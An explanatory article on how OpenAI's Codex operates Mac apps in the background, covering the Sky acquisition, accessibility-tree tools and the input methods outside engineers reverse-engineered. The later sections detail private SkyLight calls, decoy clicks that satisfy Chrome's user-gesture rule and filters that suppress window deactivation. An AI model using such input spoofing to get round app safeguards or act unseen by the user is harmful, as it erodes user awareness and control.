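# Background computer use in OpenAI's Codex app for Mac

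## What OpenAI released in April 2026 and where it came from

OpenAI released background computer use on 16 April 2026 as a feature of Codex, its agent for software work. The feature lets an AI model operate ordinary Mac apps while the user keeps working in others. The model looks at an app's window, and clicks and types in it with its own cursor. Several products already offered computer use, in which a model operates software through its graphical interface, but most of them took over the user's pointer and keyboard or ran on a separate machine.

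OpenAI has not published the feature's source code, so accounts of how it works rely on the company's descriptions, what people have found inside the installed program, and reconstructions by outsiders.

### The April release

OpenAI's announcement, *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), says that several agents can work on one Mac in parallel without interfering with the user's own work "in other apps". OpenAI's user documentation, *Computer Use*, advises people who want to keep browsing while Codex works to have it use a different browser. OpenAI therefore promises separation between apps, but not that a person and an agent can use the same app at once.

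The update went to Codex desktop app users signed in with a ChatGPT account. Computer use launched only on the Mac and was due to reach the European Union and the UK later. OpenAI announced no separate price for it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app*, ChatGPT plans from Plus upwards already included Codex usage, with extra credits for sale, and OpenAI had also opened Codex to the Free and Go plans for a limited time. The update also added a browser inside the app, image generation with gpt-image-1.5, a preview of memory that carries preferences and corrections from one task to the next, and more than 90 additional plugins.

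Computer use is a plugin, a package that adds tools and instructions to Codex. To set it up, the user opens Codex's settings, clicks Install, and grants two macOS permissions: Screen Recording, which lets Codex see the target app, and Accessibility, which lets it click and type there. Other plugins connect Codex directly to a service, often through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to a model through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. For example, Codex can use an MCP server to request a list of open bugs instead of scrolling through a bug tracker's window. OpenAI recommends the direct connection wherever an app has one, and computer use for work that Codex has to do visually.

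### What Codex is

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in repeated steps. A coding agent might read a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try again. OpenAI dates the launch of Codex to April 2025. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* presented a cloud-based agent of that name that could work on many programming tasks at once. A Mac app followed in early 2026 and a Windows version on 4 March. In the app, each piece of work has its own thread, which runs an agent. Several agents can work on the same program because each gets an isolated copy of the code.

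Codex agents work inside a sandbox, a set of limits on the files and commands they can reach directly. By default, an agent may edit files only in the folder or branch where it is working, and it must ask before running a command that needs more access, such as to the network. OpenAI's documentation warns that computer use can change things outside the project folder, for example through a click in a settings window or a mail program. The sandbox still applies to file edits and shell commands, and Codex needs separate permission for each application it operates.

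By OpenAI's count, more than 3 million developers used Codex every week in April 2026.

### Observe, act, observe again

Computer use is a loop, which OpenAI describes in *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own programs on its models. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model usually begins by requesting a screenshot. Once it has one, it returns one or more actions from a short list: click, double-click, scroll, type, press a key, drag, move the pointer, wait, or take another screenshot. The model has no direct control of the machine, so the program carries out the actions in order, then sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model replies without requesting an action, and the program treats that reply as the final answer.

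The late-2026 version of the guide includes a short example of a complete run. A web page shows that order 1042 is ready for pickup, with the other details hidden under a control labelled "Show pickup details". The model takes a screenshot, finds the control and returns a left click at its position. The program performs the click, the details open, and a new screenshot shows a locker number and a code, which the model reports. OpenAI limits this run to six requests, and the program checks that the details are open before it reports success.

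In this form of the loop, a click is a pair of coordinates on a screenshot. If the program shrinks the screenshot to save money, it must convert the coordinates back to the original scale, or the click lands in the wrong place. A window can also move between the screenshot and the click, so OpenAI's sample program looks up the control's position again just before clicking.

OpenAI's older preview tool returned one action per turn, while its replacement returns a batch of actions. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write short scripts to operate the interface and check the screen after every few actions.

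None of this documents the Mac plugin itself. A hands-on review from the Apple-focused site MacStories, *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature*, reported that Codex relies mainly on the accessibility tree and falls back on screenshots and coordinates. The accessibility tree is the structured list of windows, buttons and text fields that a Mac app exposes to screen readers.

### One pointer, one focused window

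Desktop operating systems are designed for one person to control at a time. There is one pointer, and only one window at a time has focus, meaning it receives what is typed. The simplest way to carry out a model's clicks and typing is to move the real pointer, press the real button, and send keystrokes to whichever window has focus. An agent built this way has to bring its window to the front and keep it there. If the user clicks into an email while the agent is typing, the rest of the agent's text goes into the email.

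*UFO2* (2025), a paper about agents on Windows, describes existing agents as seizing the mouse and keyboard for long periods, making the computer effectively unusable in the meantime. Products on the Mac had the same problem. In March 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic let its Claude model point, click and navigate on the user's own screen (*Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only one session at a time could use the computer, and it kept control until it exited, even if its task had finished earlier. A second session got an error message. Claude hid the user's other apps while it worked.

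Other developers gave the agent a computer of its own. *InfantAgent-Next* (2025) confines its agent to a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, so that it cannot alter or delete the user's files. OpenAI had already taken this approach with ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, which worked on "its own computer", according to OpenAI as quoted in TechRadar's *Your Mac just got smarter*. *UFO2* takes a middle approach, running the agent in a second Windows session on the user's machine. The session appears as a movable window containing a working replica of the user's desktop.

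Running an agent on a separate machine protects the user, and OpenAI still advises developers to use an isolated desktop or a fresh browser profile. But this also keeps the agent away from much of what makes it useful. *OpenGCUA* (2026) points out that a person's computer holds files, open tabs, application windows and signed-in accounts left from earlier use. A fresh virtual machine has none of these until someone copies them in or signs in again.

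Background computer use lets the agent work on the user's real desktop without taking over the pointer, the keyboard focus or the front window. Caffrey Lynch, of OpenAI's communications staff, described it to reporters before the release as using apps in the background "as opposed to taking over your entire computer". VentureBeat, which attended that briefing, noted that Claude's desktop app could not do this across all of a user's apps. The difference was real in April, but Anthropic now describes Claude in its help pages as working in background windows too, on macOS 15 or later.

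An agent working behind other windows needs an image of the particular window or tab it is using, because a screenshot of the whole desktop shows whatever is on top. An agent trying to inspect a product page in the background may otherwise capture an unrelated login page. Even when the agent can see a background window, some operations may fail there. *OpenGCUA* recommends using background methods where the system supports them and coordinating with the user before taking the foreground for anything else.

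*Sidekick* (2026), a study of how people multitask alongside such agents, found that agents running in the background gave no clear signal of progress or completion. In its evaluation with 30 participants, a display that kept people aware of the agent's state helped them step in when it went wrong, without disturbing their main task. In *Sidekick*, "background" means that the user's attention is elsewhere, and the agent may still control the only pointer. The Codex feature addresses the problem of the user and agent competing for the controls, but it doesn't determine how closely the user watches the agent.

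### Sky

OpenAI bought much of this capability. Ari Weinstein and Conrad Kramer created Workflow, an automation app that Apple acquired in 2017 and turned into Shortcuts, its tool for chaining actions from different apps. According to iDrop News' *Meet Your Mac's New AI Copilot, from the Makers of Shortcuts*, the two left Apple in 2023 and founded Software Applications Incorporated with Kim Beverett. The company worked in secret for two years before revealing Sky, an assistant for the Mac, in May 2025. MacSparky's *The Original Workflow Team is Back with Sky* (2025) reported that people could sign up for news about Sky but not yet use it.

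The fullest description from that time is MacStories' *From the Creators of Shortcuts, Sky Extends AI Integration and Automation*, written after two weeks with an early test version. Sky opened as a small floating text field and accepted requests in plain language. It could read the contents of any window, whether or not it was in front, using technologies built into macOS. It acted through tools for Calendar, Messages, Finder and other apps, and through scripts that users added. In one test, the reviewer selected a table of flights in an email app and asked for calendar events. Sky read the table from the window and prepared three events for approval.

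In that preview's examples, Sky reads windows and calls tools but doesn't click through an app with a cursor. MacStories later wrote that the version of Sky it had tested over several months of 2025 did have computer use, though it was slower than in Codex. The preview also included a guess that OpenAI or Apple might want to buy the company, and mentioned that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already an investor.

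The purchase came on 23 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) said it would bring Sky's "deep macOS integration" into ChatGPT and that the whole team would join. It also disclosed that a fund associated with Altman had held a passive investment in the company and that two independent board committees had approved the deal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Apple Employees* (2025) reported that the team had roughly a dozen people and that the parties did not disclose the price.

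Computer use on the user's own Mac appeared in Codex before it reached ChatGPT. When VentureBeat asked why, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said Codex was OpenAI's most powerful agent and already worked on the user's computer.

OpenAI's April announcement does not mention Sky, but a MacStories review found that the computer use plugin in Codex's installed configuration file points to a program named SkyComputerUseClient. The name establishes that the plugin descends from Sky, but not how much of Sky's code is still in use. The review also said that the steps for granting permissions came from Sky and that the on-screen cursor was new. Voorhees (2026) also wrote that Computer Use came with the acquisition, in the introduction to *Inside OpenAI’s Codex with Andrew Ambrosino*, an interview with the Codex project lead.

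ChatGPT's Mac app probably also inherited a keyboard shortcut from Sky. In Sky, pressing both Command keys captured an image of the front window along with its text. In ChatGPT's Mac app, the same two keys now take an "Appshot", which OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes as a screenshot plus whatever text the app makes available.

OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app on 9 July 2026, according to its *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Codex remains a separate view in the new app. The feature is now called Computer Use, and users start it by typing @Computer in a chat.

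## How Codex reads an app and which actions it can take

Codex reads a Mac app through a text list of the controls in a window and a picture of that window. The model acts by naming a control from the list, or by pointing to a spot in the picture when the list doesn't help. OpenAI installs the finished programs on users' Macs, where people can look through the files and call the tools themselves. In *Codex App の Computer Use は何をしているのか* ("What Is the Codex App's Computer Use Doing?"), Kuriyama (2026) did both in early May.

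### What the plugin installs

Kuriyama found version 1.0.780 of the plugin in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, where Codex keeps its bundled plugins. MacStories had found version 1.0.750 there in April. The working parts of Kuriyama's copy were a file of written instructions and two programs, SkyComputerUseClient and SkyComputerUseService.

The instruction file, SKILL.md, is a skill, Codex's term for guidance to the model on one kind of work. The file includes OpenAI's usual advice to prefer a dedicated plugin, but most of it covers when the model must get the user's consent before acting. Kuriyama concludes that the two programs provide the capability and the file governs how the model uses it.

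A short settings file connects Codex to a program called SkyComputerUseClient. The file contains a command that starts the client with the argument "mcp", which runs it as an MCP server, according to its help text. The client therefore provides the tools that the model can call. It is stored inside the folder of a small Mac app, Codex Computer Use, whose main program is SkyComputerUseService. Kuriyama thinks the service captures the screen and carries out the actions, but couldn't confirm it. OpenAI ships both programs in compiled form, not as readable source code.

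### From the model to the app and back

When a user asks Codex to press a button in an app, the harness (the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools) sends the model the request and a list of available skills. AI Engineer's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), a write-up of a talk by OpenAI's Dominik Kundel, explains that the harness caps this list at 2% of the text the model can take in at once. The harness can also leave out some tools until the model searches for them. OpenAI has published the harness's source code, so outsiders can check this part of the process.

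The model replies with a tool call, which contains the tool's name and arguments such as which app to use and what to click. Codex passes the call to SkyComputerUseClient, as the plugin's settings file and the client's help text show. In Kuriyama's diagram, the message travels as JSON-RPC, a common text format for calling a function in another program.

The next link, from the client to SkyComputerUseService, is an inference. Kuriyama's diagram labels it only as apparent communication between two programs on the same Mac. *cmux cua*, a set of instructions for the terminal app cmux, warns that macOS may show a permission prompt for "Codex Computer Use" (internal identifier com.openai.sky.CUAService) when Codex runs inside cmux and contacts its helper with an Apple Event, a message sent between Mac apps. This supports the idea of a separate helper process, but the Apple Event may only wake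 the helper, with clicks and screenshots travelling by another channel.

The evidence for the last link, from the service to the target app, is also indirect. Kuriyama points out that the Accessibility permission lets a program read the names and arrangement of an app's controls as well as operate them, and the returned results contained that kind of information. OpenAI says Codex can also interact with the target app's menus and the clipboard.

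The result returns along the same route. The client sends a block of text and an image to Codex, which adds them to the model's context. The model then generates its next call.

### The accessibility tree

The text comes from the accessibility tree, which Mac apps provide for screen readers. The tree consists of nested interface elements. Each element has a role, such as button or text field, and usually a label. It may also have a current value and supported actions.

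Viticci, the MacStories reviewer, learned in 2025 that Sky worked by reading this tree. He recognised the method from UI Browser, a discontinued app that displayed the same structure for people writing automation scripts. In Codex, he saw the term "accessibility tree" in the model's visible reasoning. *Codex Computer Use* (2026), an outside summary of an OpenAI demonstration video, also describes a combination of accessibility data and screenshots. OpenAI's presentation, Viticci's account of Sky and the output that Kuriyama recorded are consistent on the use of accessibility data.

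Here is an invented example. A small window for creating a reminder might reach the model like this:

```
0  window "New reminder"
1    text field "Title", empty
2    checkbox "Repeat weekly", off
3    group
4      button "Cancel"
5      button "Save"
```

The indentation shows which elements contain others. To set a weekly reminder to water the plants, the model can put "Water the plants" into element 1, click element 2 and click element 5. These actions don't require the elements' positions on the screen. Once the window closes, number 5 may belong to a different control or to nothing, so the model needs a new list before it acts again.

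To click a Save button, a model that has only a screenshot must estimate the button's position in the image, perhaps 430 pixels from the left and 260 from the top. If the estimate is slightly off, the click may land on Cancel. If the window has moved since the screenshot, even a perfect estimate fails. A numbered element avoids both problems because the program can get the button itself or its current position from macOS.

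The tree can also include text that isn't visible, such as the lower part of a long list, according to *Codex Computer Use*. With screenshots alone, the model would have to scroll and take more of them. The same summary says that a text-only model, such as OpenAI's Codex Spark, can operate an app when the tree is good enough. Viticci used Spark for simpler tasks in Codex, which suggests that the tree was sometimes enough without a screenshot. Kuriyama suspects that the numbered controls are part of why Codex feels fast.

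Codex can also use the tree to reach controls that scripting can't. Many automation tools use AppleScript, a language for sending commands to apps, but an app responds only to the commands its developer has provided. Viticci asked both Codex and Perplexity's Personal Computer, a rival agent, to play an album in Apple's Music app. Personal Computer stopped before playing it because its AppleScript connection couldn't press Play. Codex opened the album with its own cursor and started the music.

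### The nine tools

Kuriyama's copy of the server offered nine tools. Two of them read and seven act.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| `list_apps` | Nothing | Returns the apps that are running or that the user has opened in the last 14 days |
| `get_app_state` | An app's name, file path or identifier | Returns the accessibility tree and a screenshot of the app's active window |
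| `click` | An app, plus an element number or a point in the screenshot | Clicks there |
| `perform_secondary_action` | An element and one of its other actions | Does something other than an ordinary click, such as opening a control's menu |
| `set_value` | An element and a new value | Changes the contents of a control directly |
| `scroll` | A place and a direction | Scrolls there |
| `drag` | A start and an end | Drags from one to the other |
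| `press_key` | A key or combination | Presses it |
| `type_text` | Some text | Types it |

The first three rows follow the descriptions the server gives the model. The other six describe what each tool's name suggests, so the exact arguments may differ.

The server's description of `get_app_state` requires the model to call the tool once per turn before interacting with an app. This gives the model a current list of elements to choose from. The call also starts a session with the app if there isn't one already.

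Some of the tools overlap. In the reminder window, the model could fill in the title in one step with `set_value`, or click the field and enter the text with `type_text`, as a person would. Typing may be the better choice where an app reacts to each letter, for example by suggesting search terms. The model can also scroll with either `scroll` or the Page Down key.

None of the nine tools selects a particular phrase in a document, so the model would have to drag across the words or move the text cursor with key presses. *Open Computer Use* (2026), an independent project that offers the same nine tools on Mac, Windows and Linux, adds a tenth on the Mac called `select_text`. It takes a phrase exactly as it appears in the tree, and either selects it or places the cursor before or after it. If the phrase occurs more than once, the model must also supply some of the surrounding text. Otherwise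 the tool reports an error, because choosing the first match could lead the model to change the wrong sentence. Kuriyama's list from OpenAI's server has no such tool.

The same project's guide, reposted as *open computer use*, advises users to run a sequence of calls in one process so that the element numbers remain usable. In that program, at least, the numbers are temporary labels held in memory. OpenAI requires a new reading of the app in each turn, which suggests that Codex's numbers are temporary too.

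### A click in the Stocks app

Kuriyama tried the tools on Apple's Stocks app. A call to `list_apps` returned each app's name and identifier and marked the ones that were running. Chrome, Finder and Visual Studio Code were running, while Stocks was listed as com.apple.stocks but wasn't running.

Kuriyama then called `get_app_state` for Stocks. The app had never been opened on that Mac, so the result showed its welcome screen, with a greeting and a Continue button. Both were in Japanese because an app's tree lists labels in the language the app displays.

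To get past the unfamiliar app's welcome screen, Codex clicked Continue and then read the app again. The new state contained news stories and a watchlist, which showed the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index, at 62,713.65, down 120.19.

Kuriyama also recorded the data for one click. The call specified the server "computer-use", the tool `click`, the app com.apple.stocks and element 12, but no coordinates. The result consisted of a PNG image and a text description of the window, apparently taken from the accessibility tree. Kuriyama describes only one click in Stocks, so element 12 was presumably the Continue button.

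The result of a click includes both the text and a screenshot, so the model can check what happened without a separate request. In OpenAI's loop for developers, the model also gets a new screenshot, but the plugin returns text along with it.

The test doesn't show how much the image and the text each contributed. The share price was legible in the image and may also have been in the text, and Kuriyama credits both. Stocks was also an easy case because Apple made the app and designed the accessibility system. Other developers' apps can be much harder to read through that system.

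### Where the tree falls short

Some apps don't build a full tree until another program asks for one. These include apps based on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, or Electron, a framework that uses Chromium to turn web pages into desktop apps. According to a draft change by the developer f-trycua to a comparable program that lets agents operate Mac apps, such apps, including the browser Arc and the code editor Visual Studio Code, start with the tree for their web content switched off. The first reading may therefore be empty or contain only the title bar, and a model that trusted it would conclude that the window had no buttons. With the proposed change, the program requests the full tree before it reads the window.

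OpenAI hasn't said how Codex handles this. When Viticci had Codex read channels in Slack, an Electron app, it returned a usable summary. It may have requested the full tree or read the screenshots.

Other apps provide little information for the tree. A drawing program, a game or a remote desktop window often draws its contents as a single image, so macOS may detect only one large canvas where a person sees dozens of shapes and buttons. *Codex Computer Use* says Codex's reliability still needs testing in all of these cases, as well as in older apps and those that use custom controls. Even in an ordinary app, a developer may have forgotten to label a button that shows only an icon. The tree then lists a button with no name, while the picture shows a recognisable dustbin icon.

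The screenshot covers these gaps. The model can look at the image, choose a point and give `click` its coordinates. According to Viticci, Codex does this only as a fallback. A comparable program, *cua driver*, similarly has instructions to use the named controls first and, if they can't reach the target, to take a fresh screenshot and click a point in it. These clicks have all the weaknesses of estimated coordinates. The screenshot is also the only way to judge appearance. For example, a tree can show that a Save button exists, but not that another panel is covering half of it.

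A complete tree can also be a problem if it is very large. Viticci warns that the accessibility system returns a great deal of text about every element in a window, in varying formats, and that the useful part may be 20 levels deep. Apple didn't design the system for automation. A person writing a script has to find a path through those levels and keep it working as the app changes. A language model can search the text for the right label, which makes the method more practical than it used to be, but the model still has to process all that text. *Codex Computer Use* lists the cost and delay of large trees during long tasks as an open question.

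### From nine tools to written programs

In the spring version, the model took these actions by calling one tool at a time. In newer versions, it can write short JavaScript programs that call the same kinds of functions.

The change appears in a user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Computer Use on Windows fails during app/window discovery with 0x80070003*, about plugin versions 26.730 and 26.803. The version numbers probably stand for 30 July and 3 August 2026. In both versions, the model used a JavaScript object named `sky`, with functions such as `list_apps`, `list_windows`, `get_window_state`, `click` and `launch_app`. The code ran in Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The function names resemble the old ones, but the newer functions can list and read individual windows.

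The Mac version changed in a similar way. OpenClaw is a separate agent program that can use OpenAI's plugin. Its documentation, *Codex Computer Use*, calls the original plugin "legacy" and says newer builds of the ChatGPT desktop app replace it with one named unified-computer-use. OpenClaw tests whether computer use works by asking for a list of apps. It calls `list_apps` on the original server, while on the new one it sends a line of code, `await cua.listApps()`, to a tool named `js`.

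Installed copies from around the start of September 2026 match this description. The new server gives the model a `js` tool that runs code and a `js_reset` tool that clears the session. The original client was still on the disk with its tools intact, but Codex's settings disabled it. OpenClaw also reports that the new server uses the same signed Computer Use service app. OpenAI therefore seems to have replaced the interface the model uses and kept the native Mac program beneath it.

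In a talk published by AI Engineer, Kundel explained why OpenAI has Codex write code, although his example was the browser. Codex keeps a JavaScript session open between turns, so it doesn't have to find the browser and the tab again each time. After working out the structure of one page, it can write a script that collects the same information from the pages that follow. OpenAI similarly tells developers that one piece of code can combine several actions, repeat them, or choose between them based on what it finds.

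Suppose a user wants to make 30 existing reminders repeat weekly, and each one takes three clicks in the reminder window: open it, tick the box and save. The model would need 90 calls with the original tools, and it would receive a new description and picture after every call. With code, it can change one reminder, check the result, and write a loop for the other 29.

If the twelfth reminder in the loop opens an unexpected warning, a script that doesn't check for errors will keep clicking without the model seeing what has gone wrong. *cua driver* offers both fixed sequences of actions and full scripts. It stops a sequence at the first failure and limits how long a script can run and how many calls it can make. To address the same problem, OpenAI advises developers to check the screen after every few actions.

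Using code also changes how the model learns what it can do. The original server described its nine tools and their arguments in a fixed list. A tool that runs any code can't be described so simply, so the newer server returns documentation with the result of the model's first call. This gives OpenAI more freedom to add functions, but the instructions may not match the program. In the Windows complaint, the instruction file required the model to call a function named `sky.documentation`, which the installed program didn't have.

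The new plugin also reduces how often Codex relies on the tree in Chrome. Its settings direct the model to operate Chrome through OpenAI's separate Chrome plugin unless the user asks for another method. The model still operates other Mac apps through the Computer Use service.

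## How Codex can click without taking the user's pointer

OpenAI has not documented how Codex delivers clicks and key presses to an app in the background. OpenAI's announcement mentions only that Codex has its own cursor, and the user documentation covers permissions and suitable tasks. In *Computer use in Codex*, an OpenAI video, Sky co-founder Ari Weinstein explains how Codex reads apps and why its cursor moves as it does, but not how clicks reach the app.

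The available explanations come from outside engineers who built programs that behave the same way. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026), published a week after the release, describes the method behind the open-source Cua Driver. *macOS can support two cursors at the same time*, published about a month later by the makers of the Mac agent Bridge, disputes parts of that account. A third developer, hyprcat, released a simpler program of this kind, *mac-cua*, in April. These programs show which methods work on a Mac, but not which ones OpenAI chose.

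### Why an ordinary synthetic click moves the pointer

When someone clicks a mouse, the click enters a stream of input from all the Mac's mice, trackpads and keyboards. WindowServer, the system process that manages the screen and its windows, reads this stream. It tracks the pointer, finds the window under the pointer and sends that window's app an input event, a message reporting the click.

A program can also create a click without a mouse, and engineers call this click a synthetic event. The simplest method is to call a public macOS function that adds the event to the shared stream. In Bonacci's example, the click is at position (342, 198). WindowServer handles it like any other click and moves the pointer there, because a physical click always happens where the pointer is.

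Suppose the user is writing an email while an agent needs to press Save in a reminder window. With this method, the pointer jumps away from the email. If the email covers the Save button, WindowServer sends the click to the email, because that is the topmost window at that position. If the button is visible, the click normally brings the reminder window to the front and gives it focus, so the user's next few words go into the reminder.

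According to Bonacci, every earlier computer-use tool avoided the covered-window problem by bringing the target app forward, clicking, and switching back. This method is reliable, but it interrupts the user at every click. If the target window is on another Space (a macOS virtual desktop), the whole screen switches to that Space.

### Operating a control without a click

An agent can often avoid the problem by triggering a control's own actions instead of sending a click. With the Accessibility permission, a program can press a button, set a text field's value, or move a scrollbar by a step this way. The app carries out the request internally, so the pointer's position and the order of the windows don't matter. In the reminder example, the program triggers the Save button's press action, and the email stays in front.

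Bridge reports that an agent can often complete an entire task this way in TextEdit, Finder or System Settings. Cua Driver also tries this method first, including in hidden windows. hyprcat ranks clicking at coordinates as the least reliable method, below every method that identifies a control by its place in the accessibility tree.

Codex probably works this way too, at least some of the time. The click that Kuriyama recorded in the Stocks app specified element 12 but no coordinates, and an accessibility action needs only the element. But the record would look the same if Codex had looked up the element's position and sent a click there.

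Accessibility actions are also easier to check. According to Cua's later documentation, they are the only actions whose effect the driver can confirm itself, by reading the control again. Even that check can be inconclusive, because Electron apps, web pages and iPad apps adapted for the Mac sometimes report a new value that they haven't applied. For example, a web form might report the title "Water the plants" through the accessibility system, while the page still treats the title as empty and won't save it.

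The method works only on controls that the app lists and that respond to requests. Bridge found button presses unreliable in Chrome and Electron apps when they were in the background. Bonacci found that these apps also stop updating their trees when other windows cover them, because the browser engine acts as if no other program is reading them. Apple's own Accessibility Inspector kept getting updates from a covered window, and Bonacci found through a comparison that it used a private variant of the function for watching an app. Cua Driver now uses that variant too.

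Accessibility actions can't draw on a canvas or enter text one letter at a time, so the agent has to send input events for those tasks.

### Sending a click to one app

macOS gives every running program a process number. A second public function, called `postToPid`, takes an input event and a process number and delivers the event to that process alone. The event never enters the shared stream, so WindowServer doesn't move the pointer. The event also carries its own coordinates and can identify the window it is meant for, so it can reach a window that is completely covered.

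This works well for typing. Bonacci found that key presses sent this way reach only the chosen app, so the user can type an email while the agent types "Water the plants" into a reminder. hyprcat's program uses the function for all its clicks and key presses, and Peekaboo, another Mac automation tool, uses it whenever it can identify the target app. According to its description on Glama, a directory of tools for agents, Peekaboo also has a foreground option for apps that accept input only in their focused window.

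Before acting on a click, many apps check whether the window is active, meaning that it has focus and is the app's main window. A background window normally fails this check, so the app discards the click. The sending program may still report success because it delivered the event.

hyprcat's program gets past this check by making the window active for a moment and then giving focus back to the user's app. The user may see a brief flash when the agent scrolls in certain apps or performs an action that needs an active window. Launching an app can cause one too. hyprcat puts these flashes at under a second, but someone typing quickly could still lose a few letters to the wrong window.

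Chrome is stricter. One Chrome process owns the window, and separate processes display the web pages. Bonacci found that a click sent with `postToPid` reached the window's process but not the page. A click from a real mouse carries extra data, such as a click count and a position within the window. Bonacci concluded that Chrome silently drops clicks that lack this data.

### Making a background window active

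Activating a window normally makes the app treat it as the one in use and makes WindowServer move it to the front. A background agent needs the first effect without the second. Cua and Bridge achieve this in different ways.

Bonacci took the idea from yabai, a program that arranges Mac windows in tiles and has to switch between them without constantly reordering them. Like yabai, Cua Driver uses SkyLight, a private, undocumented Apple framework through which programs communicate with WindowServer. Cua Driver sends one SkyLight message to the app the user was working in and another to the target app, which then handles input as an active app would. The target's window stays where it was because Cua Driver leaves out the SkyLight call that raises the window and may switch Spaces.

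This still wasn't enough for web pages in Chrome. Bonacci searched the list of functions in SkyLight and found another that sends an event to a single process, but by a different internal route. Chrome accepted clicks sent this way. Bonacci doesn't know why, but guesses that SkyLight marks the event as coming from a trusted part of the system.

Chrome lets a page start a video, open a window or fill the screen only after a recent user action. To satisfy this rule, Cua Driver first sends a decoy click to a point outside every window, where it presses nothing. Chrome counts the decoy as a user action and accepts the real click that follows.

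On a Mac, the first click on an inactive window usually activates the window without pressing anything in it. Bridge therefore notifies the target app that it has become active, then sends a harmless first click to the middle of its window. The app activates itself as it normally would, and Chrome and Electron apps also start to provide their full accessibility trees.

That activation would normally take the user's own app out of the foreground. Bridge prevents this with a filter that inspects events before an app receives them and discards the message macOS sends to deactivate the user's app. The filter stays in place until the agent has finished, because later clicks could trigger the same switch. Bridge's evidence includes a screenshot of Apple Music running in the background with coloured window buttons, which a Mac normally shows only on an active window.

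| | Cua | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| First choice for ordinary controls | Accessibility actions | Accessibility actions |
| How the window becomes active | Private SkyLight messages to both apps | A first click in the window, with a filter protecting the user's app |
| How clicks travel | A private SkyLight function that targets one process | The public function that targets one process, with extra data about the window |
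| How key presses travel | The public function | The public function |
| Extra step for Chrome | A decoy click outside every window | None beyond activating the window |

### Where the two accounts conflict

The clearest disagreement is about clicks on Chrome pages. Bonacci reports that the public function failed there even after Cua Driver had made the window active, and that only SkyLight's function worked. Bridge calls the SkyLight function unimportant and the public one "completely sufficient".

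Both findings could be accurate. Before Bridge sends a click through the public function, it adds a click count, a position within the window and some data fields that Apple doesn't document. The first two are on Bonacci's list of what Chrome expects from a real mouse. Bonacci's failed clicks may have lacked them, in which case Chrome's response depended on what the clicks contained and not on how they were sent. Bridge would then depend on undocumented features, even though the function it calls is public.

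Bridge and Cua also differ on activation. Bridge tried private SkyLight functions for this and found them unstable, but Cua's later documentation still lists SkyLight events as part of its method on the Mac. Cua's tests pass a background action if the target app changed as intended and the pointer, focus, window order and front app stayed the same. They also count an explicit refusal by the driver as a pass, but not a report of success when nothing changed. Nous Research recommends the driver for computer use in its Hermes agent. The SkyLight method therefore seems to work well enough for regular use.

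Bridge describes its method as extremely reliable and reports success in every app it tested, but the same article warns that some of the techniques fail entirely in certain apps. It doesn't list the apps tested or give failure rates, so its claim to be more stable than Cua is hard to assess. The two accounts also aren't independent, since Bridge used Bonacci's article as a reference.

An engineer could settle the Chrome question by sending identical clicks through both functions to the same version of the browser. To find out what OpenAI does, the engineer could write a small app that records every event it receives, then ask Codex to press a button in it from the background. If the button worked without the app receiving a click, Codex used an accessibility action. If the app received a click in the middle of the window before the one on the button, Codex's method resembles Bridge's. Monitoring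 which system functions OpenAI's program calls during the test would show whether it uses SkyLight.

The names of a program's parts are much less informative. Desktop Insights, a site that scans desktop software, examined the July 2026 version of Codex Computer Use and identified a program written in Apple's Swift language, with components for accessibility and animation, among others. One component is called EventSource, which could refer to clicks, but programmers also use that name for software that receives a stream of updates from a web server.

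In OpenAI's video, Weinstein has Codex start music in Spotify while it works in the background. Spotify builds its Mac app with Chromium, so OpenAI evidently has some way to operate such apps. The video doesn't show whether Codex used an accessibility action or a click. This matters less for Chrome itself, because newer versions of Codex normally operate it through OpenAI's separate plugin.

All of this is specific to the Mac. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026) describes the Windows version as working in the foreground.

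### The second cursor

An extra arrow appears when Codex starts to use an app. In OpenAI's video, it flies in from the side while Weinstein's own pointer stays where it was. When several tasks are running, several arrows appear.

macOS still has only one real pointer. The others are pictures that Codex draws on the screen. A click sent to one process contains its own coordinates, so nothing has to be at that spot when the click arrives. An accessibility action doesn't even use coordinates. If Codex stopped drawing the arrow, the clicks could work exactly as before. Bridge calls the floating cursor "visual theater" for this reason.

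*Open Computer Use*, the independent project with nearly the same tools as Codex, shows this separation. It includes a copy of this style of cursor movement, based on what members of the Sky team have shared publicly, and offers the animation as a separate app that people can run without an agent.

The arrow still helps the person watching, who would otherwise see text appear in fields and buttons respond with no visible cause. *Open Codex Computer Use* (2026), another independent version, includes a virtual cursor so that users can understand what the agent is doing. Weinstein gives the same reason for OpenAI's attention to how its arrow moves.

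In OpenAI's design, the arrow travels along curves and turns to face the way it is going. Weinstein compares this movement to swimming. MacStories reported in April that the arrow wiggles while the model is processing, so a pause doesn't look like a crash. It also takes its colour from the user's wallpaper.

Because the arrow is only a picture, it doesn't confirm that a click worked. It can stop on the Save button even if the app has discarded the click. A user can check the app itself to be sure.

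### What fails in the background

Cua publishes a list of cases its driver can't handle. Codex may share some of them, because many result from how macOS and the apps work. OpenAI's launch documentation mentions none of them, and nobody has published a systematic test of Codex against the list.

**Right-clicks on web pages.** In Chrome, Edge, Brave and Arc, a synthetic right-click at a point on a page becomes a left-click, so an agent that tries to copy a link's address this way will open the link instead. Cua's *Known limits*, written for the driver's first version, explains that Chromium drops the part of the event that identifies the right button unless the click came through the shared stream. Cua Driver can still open the menu for a link or button through an accessibility action. For other parts of a page, it has to bring the browser forward briefly.

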